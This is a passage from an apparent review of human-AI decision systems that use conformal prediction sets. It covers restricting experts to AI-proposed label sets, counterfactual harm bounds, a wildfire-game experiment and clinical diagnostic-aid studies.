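A strict system that offers only singletons and full lists is a division of cases, since the AI alone decides the cases with singletons and the person alone decides the rest. The best possible strict system is at least as accurate as the best possible division, because a strict system can reproduce any division in this way. In practice, a designer may fail to find the best system, especially if the model of how people choose is wrong.

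Sets between these extremes can sometimes lead to a correct answer when the AI and the person would both be wrong alone, which a division of cases can't do. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, the classifier ranks "cat" slightly above "dog", and the person would answer "bear". A division gives the case to one of them, and either would get it wrong. The set {cat, dog} rules out "bear", and the person may then see that the animal is not a cat and choose "dog".

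But a short set also risks dropping the answer the person would have given. In the example with sketches, the sets contain the true label 92% of the time, and the person picks it in 95% of those cases. The person is therefore right 87.4% of the time, compared with 85% when choosing from the full list.

Division should therefore do best when the classifier is weak on a recognisable kind of case that people handle well, as with the bandages and batteries in ObjectNet. Sets should do best when the classifier can reliably rule out wrong labels that people might choose, but often can't pick the right one. If the AI and the person confuse the same labels, the two designs may perform about equally well.

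Conformal prediction can also produce a simple division of cases by itself. If the classifier's scores add up to 1, only one label can score above 0.5, so any cut-off below 0.5 on the basic conformal score produces only sets with one label or none. When the system replaces the empty sets with the full list of labels, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did, the AI answers the cases it is confident about and the person answers the rest.

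Most of the 120 cut-offs they compared were probably of this kind, because a classifier that is right on 85% of photographs usually gives the true label a score above 0.5. So when they searched for the best cut-off, they were already comparing simple divisions with longer sets, using answers from the same pool of crowd workers under strict enforcement. They didn't test divisions that take account of what people are good at.

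### What happens when people get only some of the cases

Xu and colleagues tested dividing questions between people and the AI based on confidence, using people's unaided answers to 952 questions. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. The best division, which left more than 90% of the questions to the AI, was right 69.3% of the time, a gain far too small for the study to detect reliably.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division of questions between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the questions about deception, it was no better than chance at distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

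The study also roughly compares lists with division. The researchers divided the 122 low-confidence questions between the AI and either unaided people or people with two suggestions. Both combinations were significantly more accurate than the AI or people alone when the researchers analysed individual answers, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Over all 952 questions, the best division was right 69.3% of the time, whether people were unaided or had two suggestions.

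If a system hands a case over to a person, it may be better not to show the AI's guess. In an experiment in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people scored 57.8 on average when they saw the AI's prediction and 60.2 when they didn't (p = 0.003). Listing every possible answer without a recommendation avoids this influence, whereas the AI's short list passes on some of its mistakes.

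Babbar and colleagues combined prediction sets with a division of cases. Their system learns which cases to defer, removes them from the calibration set, and builds conformal sets for the rest. The remaining cases are easier for the classifier, so smaller sets achieve the same coverage. In a test with 100 possible labels and a simulated expert, deferring 20% of cases cut the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The smaller calibration set makes coverage less predictable, so the designer needs about 25% more calibration cases to compensate.

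In a test of this approach, 60 people each labelled 15 photographs and could choose any label. Half saw ordinary conformal sets for every photograph. The other half saw shorter sets for twelve photographs and no set for the three that the system deferred to them. This second group was right 76% of the time, against 67% for the first (p = 0.002). On the twelve photographs for which both groups saw sets, the second group's accuracy was 88% and the first group's was 81%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058). These averages imply that accuracy on the other three was roughly 28% without a set and 11% with one.

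The researchers again hand-picked the photographs. The ordinary sets for the three deferred photographs all lacked the true label, so withholding those sets could hardly do harm, whereas a real system would sometimes withhold a set that would have helped. The sets for the other twelve became shorter but still contained the true label. The experiment shows what deferral can achieve when it works as intended, but not how often it would work that way.

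It also compares the combined system only with ordinary sets, using separate groups of people who were free to answer outside the sets. None of these experiments tested strict sets against a learned division of cases on the same people. Such a test would have to give both systems the same classifier and the same record of people's past answers. Otherwise, a division based on each person's weaknesses would have an unfair advantage over sets that don't account for them.

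## How often does the restriction turn a right answer into a wrong one?

An expert who must answer from a prediction set can become more accurate on average and still get some questions wrong that they would have got right alone. In their 2024 work on harm, Straitouri and colleagues study how often this happens and how a designer can limit it.

They start from an expert who answers without the system. The system would cause *counterfactual harm* if that expert was right, but would have been wrong with the system on the same case, with everything else unchanged. An answer that was already wrong can't get worse, so those cases never count as harmed. The harm rate is the share of all cases that the system would harm. (Noorani and colleagues, whose system starts from the person's own shortlist, count only the cases in which that shortlist contained the true label.)

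### How accuracy can rise while some cases get worse

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment never kills anyone, while half of the patients who die from the second would have lived without it. The second treatment therefore harms 10% of patients and the first harms none. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that:

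**change in the average outcome = benefit − harm**

Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, the first with a benefit of 30 points and no harm, and the second with a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10.

The benefit of a prediction-set system is the share of cases in which it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases, of which the expert gets 760 right without the system.

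| Sets offered | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0 | 0 | 760 |
| Long sets | 8 | 78 | 830 |
| Medium sets | 30 | 140 | 870 |
| Top label only | 78 | 166 | 848 |

The medium sets give the highest accuracy, with a harm rate of 3%. A designer who tolerates a harm rate of only 1% has to use the long sets, which give 40 fewer right answers per thousand.

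Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the outcome of an action with what would have happened under a default action. For a prediction set, this means comparing an answer the expert gave using the system with how the expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues reverse the comparison, starting with an answer the expert gave alone and estimating how the expert would have done with the system. They consider their version more practical because the other would require someone to deploy the system, and perhaps cause harm, before estimating that harm.

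The contrast is slightly overstated, because Richens and colleagues also define the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, although calculating it requires a full causal model of the outcome. For the same experts and cases, the two definitions give the same average, since both count the cases where the expert would be right alone and wrong with the system. They differ in which answers the designer has to collect.

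### Why an experiment can't measure harm directly

As with counterfactual monotonicity, an experiment can't determine the exact harm rate, because it can only compare the average accuracy of people with and without the system. Suppose people are right 76% of the time alone and 87% with the system. The system may have corrected 11 of every 100 answers and made none wrong, or it may have corrected all 24 wrong answers and made 13 right ones wrong. Any harm rate from 0 to 13% fits the data.

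*What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that, outside degenerate cases, the exact share of people a treatment makes worse off can't be calculated from data on outcomes. It also derives the narrowest bounds the data allow, by calculating bounds for each kind of case and averaging them. Suppose half of the photographs are clear, and accuracy on them falls from 100% alone to 96% with the system. On the blurred half, it rises from 52% to 78%. The overall averages are still 76% and 87%. Everyone was right alone on the clear photographs, so the harm rate there must be exactly 4%, and the overall rate at least 2%.

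### Bounds on the harm from strict sets

Strict enforcement is certain to cause some harm, because an expert can't give the right answer if the set omits it. The next table sorts 1,000 cases, invented to match the row for medium sets, by the expert's unaided answer and by whether the set contains the true label.

| | True label in the set | True label missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 730 | 30 | 760 |
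| Wrong alone | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The system certainly causes harm in the 30 cases where the expert was right without it and the prediction set omits the true label. The harm rate is therefore at least 3%, whatever one assumes about how people choose from the sets.

The harm is exactly 3% under counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that an expert who picks the right answer from a list would also pick it from any shorter version that still includes the true label. An unaided expert chooses from the full list, and any prediction set is a shorter version of that list, so the expert would still be right in the other 730 cases. The designer can then calculate harm from unaided answers alone, by having a computer build the set for each past case and counting the cases where the expert was right but the set omits the true label.

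This also links harm to coverage. Under the same assumption:

**harm rate = (1 − coverage) × share of the cases with a missing true label that the expert gets right alone**

Here the harm rate is 7% × 30/70 = 3%. The harm rate can't exceed the miss rate, so an ordinary conformal system with α = 0.05 keeps harm to at most 5% on average. A designer who cares only about harm can often allow lower coverage, because omitting the true label does no harm when the expert would have missed it anyway. Omissions do the most harm when experts do well on the cases where the classifier does badly.

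Interventional monotonicity concerns only averages, so it allows for more harm. Experts alone gave 200 wrong answers in the 930 cases whose sets contain the true label. With the system, they would give at most 200 wrong answers in those cases, but these might not be the same 200 cases. At worst, experts would correct all 200 old errors and make 200 new ones among the 730 cases they had got right. Adding the 30 cases where harm is certain gives 230, so the harm rate is between 3% and 23%.

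In that worst case, experts would get only 730 answers right with the system, fewer than they do alone. If an experiment shows that they get 870 right, as in the table of set lengths, then they gave only 60 wrong answers from sets that contained the true label. The system therefore harmed at most 30 + 60 = 90 cases, or 9%. This tighter bound, a step in the proof by Straitouri and colleagues, needs neither monotonicity assumption. It requires people to use the system, which the researchers studying harm wanted to avoid, but a trial with photographs whose answers are known would endanger nobody.

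### How to keep harm below a limit

To limit harm, Straitouri and colleagues adapt conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced. It limits the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the sets grow. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook.

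For harm, the loss is 1 if the expert was right alone and the set omits the true label. Assuming counterfactual monotonicity, the designer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n calibration cases, each with the true label and an expert's unaided answer.
2. For each cut-off, build the sets and count the harmed cases, k.
3. Permit the cut-off if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the harm limit.

The extra 1 in step 3 counts the next case as harmed, to allow for not knowing its result. With 120 calibration cases and a harm limit of 5%, k + 1 can't exceed 6.05, so the designer can permit a cut-off only if it harms five or fewer of those cases. With a limit of 1%, k + 1 can't exceed 1.21, so a single harmed case rules out the cut-off.

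Harm never increases as the sets grow, so every cut-off above the lowest permitted one is also permitted. The designer can choose the most accurate of them without weakening the guarantee. Searching for the best α, by contrast, breaks the usual coverage guarantee if the designer uses the same calibration cases to choose α and to calibrate the sets.

A small calibration set can make the procedure reject a cut-off that meets the harm limit or accept one that exceeds it. With 120 cases, a cut-off with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, passes only 55% of the time, because a single harmed case excludes it. With 1,200 cases, the rule allows 11 harmed cases, and the same cut-off passes about 98% of the time. A cut-off with a harm rate of 2%, double the limit, has about a 9% chance of showing no harm in 120 cases and passing. Such a pass doesn't violate the guarantee, which holds on average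 over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn.

The guarantee also assumes that cases and experts stay the same. Calibration on past answers therefore doesn't work for the multi-round exchanges in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, because people adapt to the AI's sets.

### How much harm the experiments found

Straitouri and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated experts, who had to choose from the prediction sets. A model fitted to people's unaided answers generated the experts' choices. The researchers combined these experts with five classifiers and repeated every test on 50 random splits of the noisy photographs, using a tenth of the photographs for calibration. At noise level 110, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%, and the simulated experts' accuracy on their own was 77.1%.

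With all five classifiers, every cut-off that restricted the experts at all caused some harm. The cut-offs that the procedure permitted usually kept harm within the limit, whether it was 1% or 5%, but the procedure often excluded others that would have done so too. The most accurate cut-offs caused more harm than the 1% limit allows. The researchers plot this trade-off but don't report by how many points the limit lowers accuracy.

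At noise levels 80 and 95, where people are more accurate alone, there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and harm. Scoring labels differently did not change the main findings. With larger calibration sets, the procedure more often allowed cut-offs with harm close to 1%, which were also among the most accurate.

The second test used crowd workers' answers about the photographs at level 110, given when they could choose only from the set. The classifier was VGG-19, the most accurate of the five. The crowd workers' accuracy differed from the simulated experts', but the trade-off had the same shape.

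In this test, the researchers measured accuracy when people used the system, but they calculated harm from unaided answers, so they did not observe anyone losing a right answer. The calculation assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which here means that a shorter list never misleads people if it still contains the true label. No experiment can verify this assumption. If it is wrong, the real harm rates are higher than the calculated ones. The finding that every restriction causes some harm would still hold, but the finding that a cut-off keeps harm within a 1% limit might not.

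### How wide the bounds are in practice

When Straitouri and colleagues assumed only interventional monotonicity, the upper bound on harm for VGG-19 was about 23% at every cut-off. A hospital would learn little from hearing that a system harms between 1% and 23% of patients.

The upper bound is too high at both ends of the range. When the set contains all sixteen labels, the system changes nothing, so the true harm rate is zero. The bound is still about 23% because it includes every case that people got wrong alone. When the set contains only the top label, the harm rate is the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the classifier is wrong. The reported accuracies and the upper bound imply that this share is about 8%. The true harm rate is harder to determine between these two extremes.

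The bound is also hard to use with conformal risk control, which needs a loss that never rises as sets grow. The first part of the bound falls as sets grow, because fewer of them omit a true label that the expert knew, but the second part rises, because more of them contain a true label that the expert missed. The 2024 method therefore splits the harm limit between the two parts. The first part gives a lowest permitted cut-off and the second a highest, and sometimes no cut-off satisfies both. Since the two parts add up to about 23% for VGG-19, this method can't reliably certify any cut-off at a limit of 5%.

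*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) removes the technical obstacle by separating the original proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises makes the choice of cut-off *stable*, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly affects the result. Second, stability gives the guarantee. A designer can therefore use a loss that sometimes rises if the choice of cut-off is stable for some other reason.

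*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares simpler workarounds. One replaces each case's loss with its worst loss at the current cut-off or any higher one. In the example with 1,000 cases, all 240 that the expert got wrong when working alone would then count as harmed, because the full list always contains the true label. The bound would rise from 23% to 27%. Tightening the bound takes either stronger assumptions or data from people using the system, rather than better mathematics for controlling it.

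Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, make stronger assumptions in a related problem. A hospital has run a randomised trial of one AI model and wants to know how patients would fare with an updated model, without running another trial. The researchers assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that doctors trust a model more when it performs well on a given kind of patient, and that this trust improves outcomes when the model is right but worsens them when it is wrong. In a simulation, these assumptions gave narrower bounds on the updated model's effect than earlier methods did.

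Trial data can contradict either assumption. If patients do worse on average with a model that was right about them than with one that was wrong, the first assumption is false. Passing such a test doesn't prove an assumption, because the test compares averages and the assumption is about individuals. The method also bounds only the average outcome, so it doesn't show how many patients the new model would make worse off. Still, similar tests could help designers find out which assumptions about prediction sets are plausible. Straitouri and colleagues made a start by checking interventional monotonicity separately for photographs with the same true label. Except on the easiest photographs, crowd workers were again more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label.

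### Errors with different consequences

Like accuracy, the harm rate weights all mistakes equally, so losing a correct diagnosis of melanoma counts the same as losing a correct diagnosis of a harmless mole. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting errors by their consequences. Richens and colleagues' definition of harm already does this, because it measures how much worse off a person is.

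*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) gives priority to preventing severe errors in a system that builds a set of diagnoses and then uses a formula to choose an action. It adds a penalty for any set that would lead to a dangerous action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma, and the penalty is larger when the classifier considers a severe disease more likely. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the share of severe cases that received a dangerous action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. However, the system also became more cautious with other patients, and the average loss from its decisions, on a scale that clinicians helped to set, rose from 0.39 to 1.18. Always taking the safe action would have given an average loss of 2.94.

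These tests used past images and modelled actions, and no doctor took part. The method also counts dangerous actions whether or not a doctor would have done better alone, so it doesn't measure counterfactual harm. Its sets would be of little use to someone who had to choose from them, because for skin lesions they contained an average of about six of the eight possible diagnoses.

### Harm that falls on one group

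Like average coverage, a low harm rate can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease that doctors recognise in 30 of them, and the system always leaves this disease out of the set. If the system harms nobody else, the harm rate is 3%, within a limit of 5%. But doctors who use the system will misdiagnose all 40 patients.

A designer can set a separate harm limit for each group, but this requires more data. Under the rule in step 3, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit, even if none of those cases is harmed.

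Li and Yu use a stricter test that also accounts for the number of policies they compared, and they make no claim about a group unless the data support it. At a limit of 5%, they could certify their system for skin lesions overall and for melanoma, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The system made no dangerous errors on the 42 calibration cases of this cancer, but with so few cases the true rate could have been as high as 21.6%. At a limit of 1%, they could certify nothing. For the chest X-rays, certification would have required at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and they had 366.

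Making sets less likely to omit the right answer for one group can also make the task harder for that group. When Cresswell and colleagues gave each age group its own cut-off for the occupation photographs, the largest gap in coverage between groups fell from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the largest gap in average set size rose from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. People in that study could choose any label, and across its tasks, differences in how much groups benefited followed set size and the number of single-label sets more closely than coverage.

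### Whether to limit harm at all

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that counterfactual harm is a poor guide to decisions. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die; the rest still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; half are cured, with side effects |
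| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis; one-sixth are cured, without side effects |

The ranking of outcomes, from worst to best, is death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent disease, cure with side effects and cure without them. Under this ranking, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who changed treatment whenever at least as many patients would benefit as be harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to score each outcome and compare the average scores, because averages always produce a consistent order.

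The circle can't arise when answers are simply right or wrong, because the comparison then puts systems in the same order as accuracy does. The share of cases where only the first system is right, minus the share where only the second is right, equals the difference in their accuracy. The circle could arise if designers graded errors by severity but still counted only how many cases got better or worse. They can avoid it by also measuring how much each case changes.

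It is harder to explain why a lost right answer should matter more than a missed correction. In the table of set lengths, moving from medium to long sets prevents harm in 22 cases but leaves 62 other errors uncorrected. Someone who cares only about the number of right answers would keep the medium sets. Richens and colleagues allow for a different view by giving harm extra weight. With these figures, the long sets are better only if one lost right answer counts for more than about 2.8 corrected ones. A harm limit doesn't state that weight, so a designer who sets one at 1% may be accepting far more uncorrected errors than they realise.

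## Does narrowing help in sequences of decisions and in professional work?

In many jobs, each decision changes the next. A fire commander who sends a crew to the wrong side of a forest has a bigger fire an hour later, whereas a crowd worker who mislabels a noisy photograph doesn't make the next one harder. One large experiment has required people to choose from the AI's set in decisions that affect later ones, but its participants were players recruited online. The evidence from professionals comes mostly from studies in which clinicians saw a list and could ignore it.

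### A wildfire game with some moves blocked

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* reports the experiment. The paper came out in October 2025 and was presented at AISTATS 2026, a conference on AI and statistics. The researchers recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, and each played ten games.

Each game shows a forest of 10 by 10 tiles, some of them on fire. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may then spread to healthy tiles next to them. A burning tile has a 10% chance of igniting a neighbouring tile with one tree and a 90% chance of igniting one with nine trees. A fire that the player doesn't put out dies after three turns. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles when no fires are left.

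The AI agent is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games to estimate how well the rest of a game will go after each possible move. The system uses these estimates to choose which burning tiles the player may put out. Enforcement is strict, since the other burning tiles look faded and the player can't select them.

In this game, no move counts as the true label. Two moves may be almost equally good, and a tile that the system blocks on one turn may be available on the next. A player whose best move is blocked therefore loses some trees, whereas an expert whose set leaves out the true label can't answer correctly. Without a true label, there is also no coverage to aim for, so the system doesn't use conformal prediction.

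### How ε sets the number of moves

On each turn, the system rescales the agent's estimates so that the best burning tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It always permits the best tile. It permits any other tile if:

**the tile's score + a small random boost ≥ 1 − ε**

The designer sets ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 the player can put out any burning tile, and at ε = 0 the only option is usually the agent's top choice.

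Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0. At ε = 0.10 the limit is 0.90, so the first two tiles are available without any boost. Every tile gets the same boost on a given turn. The third tile needs a boost of at least 0.02 to become available, which happens on about 5% of such turns. At ε = 0.11 it would be available on about 32% of them, and at ε = 0.12 on all of them.

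Without the boost, the third tile would go from never available to always available at exactly 0.12. With it, a small change in ε makes only a small change to the chance of each set. This gives players' average results the smoothness that the search for the best ε relies on. The search works as follows:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people play four games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
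2. Drop a half if its midpoint did much worse than the best one. The margin allows for luck and for the possibility that another ε in the same half is better than the midpoint.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half, halve the margin, and play four times as many games at each new midpoint.
4. Repeat until the budget of games runs out, then keep the midpoint with the best average.

The researchers tested the search by replaying recorded games, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had done with the noisy photographs. The search came closer to the best ε than a simpler method that divided the same number of games equally among 100 values of ε. One successful run had a budget of 30,000 games, but people had played only 16,000, so it must have reused some. Those 16,000 games cost £5,280, so a live search with 30,000 would cost about £10,000.

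The proof behind the search puts an upper bound on the chance that the search goes wrong, but at the settings used in the replay this bound exceeds 100% by the second round, so the proof gives no assurance. The evidence that the search works is therefore the replay itself.

### How much the players added

With the best ε, players using the system did 29.65% better than people who could put out any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. Performance here is the number of tiles that caught fire, with later losses counted slightly less. For every 100 tiles that people lost without the system, the agent alone lost about 72, and people with the system lost about 70. The agent alone therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided people.

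The best results came with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, where the advantage over the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The researchers picked this range after seeing the results, which tends to make an advantage look larger and more certain than it is. However, several other values of ε also gave complementarity, so the advantage is probably not just luck.

A gain of 2% over a much stronger agent is small, but it is interesting because the players had the same information about the board as the agent. The paper's motivating examples are cases where a person knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient said to a doctor. In the game, the players can only have helped by judging better than the agent between moves that it rated almost equal.

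It is less clear that the 2% gain requires a person. The experiment had no condition in which a simple program chose among the permitted tiles. When planning the study, the researchers wrote such programs to stand in for people, but they report only that the programs did best with ε below 0.3, not how they compared with the agent. If a program could have achieved the same gain, there would be little reason to have a person make every move.

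The study also had no lenient condition, in which players could see which tiles the agent rated highly but still choose others. Players either faced blocked moves or, at ε = 1, saw no advice. The 30% gain shows that players benefited from the agent's knowledge, but they might have done just as well, or better, if they had been free to click on the faded tiles. The main evidence directly comparing strict and lenient enforcement still comes from the noisy photographs.

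### Clinicians who could search beyond the list

The most informative study of professionals on this question is *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), which tested a clerical task. Four clinicians and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students marked the medical terms in hospital notes and linked each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. When someone marked a term, the software listed ten possible entries, but participants could ignore the list and search the whole vocabulary.

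The six people who saw the ordinary lists seemed to know when to look further. They searched 17% of the time when the list contained a correct entry and 85% of the time when it didn't. They labeled a term in a median of 3 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for people with no list.

By a rough estimate from these figures, strict enforcement would have lost more correct answers than it gained. The lists contained a correct entry for 83% of terms, and for those terms people chose a listed entry 96% of the time. Forcing them to stay in the list could have corrected at most the other 4%, or about 3 terms in every hundred. For the 17% of terms whose lists had no correct entry, people still got about half right by searching, and strict enforcement would have lost all of those correct answers, or about 8 terms in every hundred.

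Enforcing the lists would therefore have lowered accuracy on this task by about five percentage points, even on generous assumptions. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the lists would have to contain a correct entry more than 92% of the time for enforcement to raise accuracy. The crowd workers with noisy photographs probably too often chose answers outside sets that contained the correct one, but these clinicians rarely did.

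They were worse at noticing omissions they had no reason to expect. For a third group of seven, Levy and colleagues removed the correct entry from some lists. People searched for 73% of these terms and got 53% of them right, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a near miss, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. They still did far better than they would have with a strict list, which would have ruled out every correct answer.

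In a second stage, the software marked and labelled many of the terms in advance. When it marked a term correctly but labelled it wrongly, the typical user accepted the label 17% of the time. People also marked fewer of the terms that the software had missed (a median of 58%, against 74% for people who started from an unmarked page), although they all said that the software's marks made the remaining terms easier to find. A prediction set for a photograph can't have this effect, because the person doesn't have to decide which questions to ask, whereas hospital staff often do.

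### Lists of possible diagnoses

In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (2021), Way, Gupta and colleagues tested a tool that suggests possible skin conditions. Twenty primary care doctors and twenty nurse practitioners reviewed 1,048 past cases covering 120 conditions, each using the tool for half of the cases. They could give up to five diagnoses per case and didn't have to choose them from the tool's list.

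With the tool, the doctors' rate of agreement with a panel of three dermatologists rose from 48% to 58% of cases, and the nurse practitioners' rate rose from 46% to 58%. The gain was less certain in cases where a biopsy had established whether the condition was malignant, precancerous or benign. In those cases, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points for doctors (95% confidence interval −1 to 7) and 8 for nurse practitioners (3 to 13). Reviews took a few seconds longer with the tool.

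Specialists gained less from a list in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, to four groups. One group had no help. The others saw either a single diagnosis, five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, all from GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer ones have far outperformed. Everyone typed their own diagnosis for 20 cases, so they could give one that GPT-4 hadn't suggested.

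| Help | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

When the model's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists with the list followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the comments were also wrong. Those with a single diagnosis followed a wrong one 25% to 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete list, so doctors stop thinking of others. That would be worrying for prediction sets, but the comparison is based on very few cases. The model's first suggestion was wrong in seven of the 20 cases for the list and five for the single diagnosis, and these weren't all the same cases. The list also always had five entries, so its length didn't reflect how unsure the model was.

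Set-valued advice had a better result in a trial with cardiologists. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other received a set of them. Sets led to more accurate readings, especially in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). The abstract doesn't state whether the cardiologists could answer outside the sets, though its claim that sets promote "human integration and control" sounds like advice rather than restriction. The advice came from a simulated AI, so the trial tests the format and not how well a real classifier would fill the sets.

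If these cardiologists were free to leave the set, no study described here has tested strict enforcement on specialists. Two others compared real conformal sets with specialists' opinions, without asking anyone to use the sets:

- *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true label but often added labels that the experts thought unlikely.
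- An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes sets for skin samples. In 56 cases, pathologists had split three to two over the diagnosis. The set contained the minority's diagnosis in 64% of them.

The second result shows a problem that doesn't arise with photographs of dogs. If the majority's diagnosis is treated as the true label, a set that leaves out the minority's diagnosis isn't counted as wrong. If the pathologists had been required to choose from the set, those who disagreed with the majority could not have recorded their diagnosis in about 20 of the 56 cases, and they may have been right in some of them.

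### What happens as the AI improves

Suppose a classifier's scores are reliable probabilities, and a designer is deciding whether to add the second most likely label to a set that contains only the first. Call their probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let a be the person's chance of choosing correctly when one of the two is true. Adding the second label gains p₂ × a, from the cases where it is true and the person picks it. It loses p₁ × (1 − a), from the cases where the first label is true and the person is tempted away. The addition therefore pays only if:

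**a > p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)**

| Probability of the top label | Probability of the second label | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 99.2% |

Almost anyone with relevant knowledge can help with the case in the first row, but hardly anyone can help with the last. As a classifier improves, more of its cases look like the last row, so it offers more sets with only one answer and leaves the person fewer real choices. The person also has less room to improve accuracy. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, even a perfect expert can add only one percentage point.

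In some diagnostic tests, clinicians assisted by an AI have already done worse than the AI alone. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult cases. The clinicians' lists contained the right diagnosis in 36.1% of cases without the AI, 44.4% with ordinary search tools and 51.7% with the AI. The AI's own lists contained it in 59.1%. The clinicians were free to depart from the AI's suggestions, and on balance doing so made their lists less accurate.

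GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues. Its list of five diagnoses contained the right one in 80% of cases, so radiologists required to choose from the list could have been right in at most 80% of cases. The same model reached 80% alone when it reasoned step by step.

Some specialists still outperform some AI models. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which doctors and an image model called PanDerm sorted skin lesions into nine categories. Dermatologists with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time, and the average physician was right 65.9% of the time. PanDerm did about as well as mid-career doctors and better than novices. If a clinic required every doctor to use this model's top label, novices would become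 more accurate, but the most experienced dermatologists would become less accurate.

The study also found that doctors were more willing than the model to call a harmless lesion malignant, because they wanted to avoid missing a cancer. This lowers their accuracy in telling malignant lesions from harmless ones, but patients may well want doctors to be this cautious.

Letting people with little training choose the answer may add very little. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases with AI advice that they could reject. The non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI. A prediction set with only one answer would give them the same benefit with less effort.

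A doctor who knows something the classifier doesn't, for example that a mole has started to bleed, can be right more often than the formula requires even when the classifier is confident. This advantage doesn't disappear when the classifier gets better at reading photographs, though it shrinks if the classifier also receives the patient's history. Most of the studies here can't measure this advantage because they showed people past cases on a screen, with little or no information that the AI lacked.

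Without extra information, a person can still help if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Byun and Wilder found that language models tend to share people's mistakes. When they told the models to focus on factors that others might have missed, the errors became noticeably less alike, but the overlap didn't consistently disappear. They suggest that developers train models to supply what people lack.

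## Can experts still catch the AI's errors?

A doctor whose mistakes differ from the AI's can help catch its errors, but under strict enforcement the doctor can choose only from the labels in the set. If a patient has melanoma and the system offers only eczema and psoriasis, the doctor can't enter the right diagnosis.

An expert may not think of the correct answer if the AI leaves it off the list. Someone who reads a list of two diseases will naturally ask which fits better, and may not ask whether a third would fit better than both. When Levy and colleagues removed the correct entry from clinicians' lists, some clinicians chose a similar but incorrect one, even though they could search for others.

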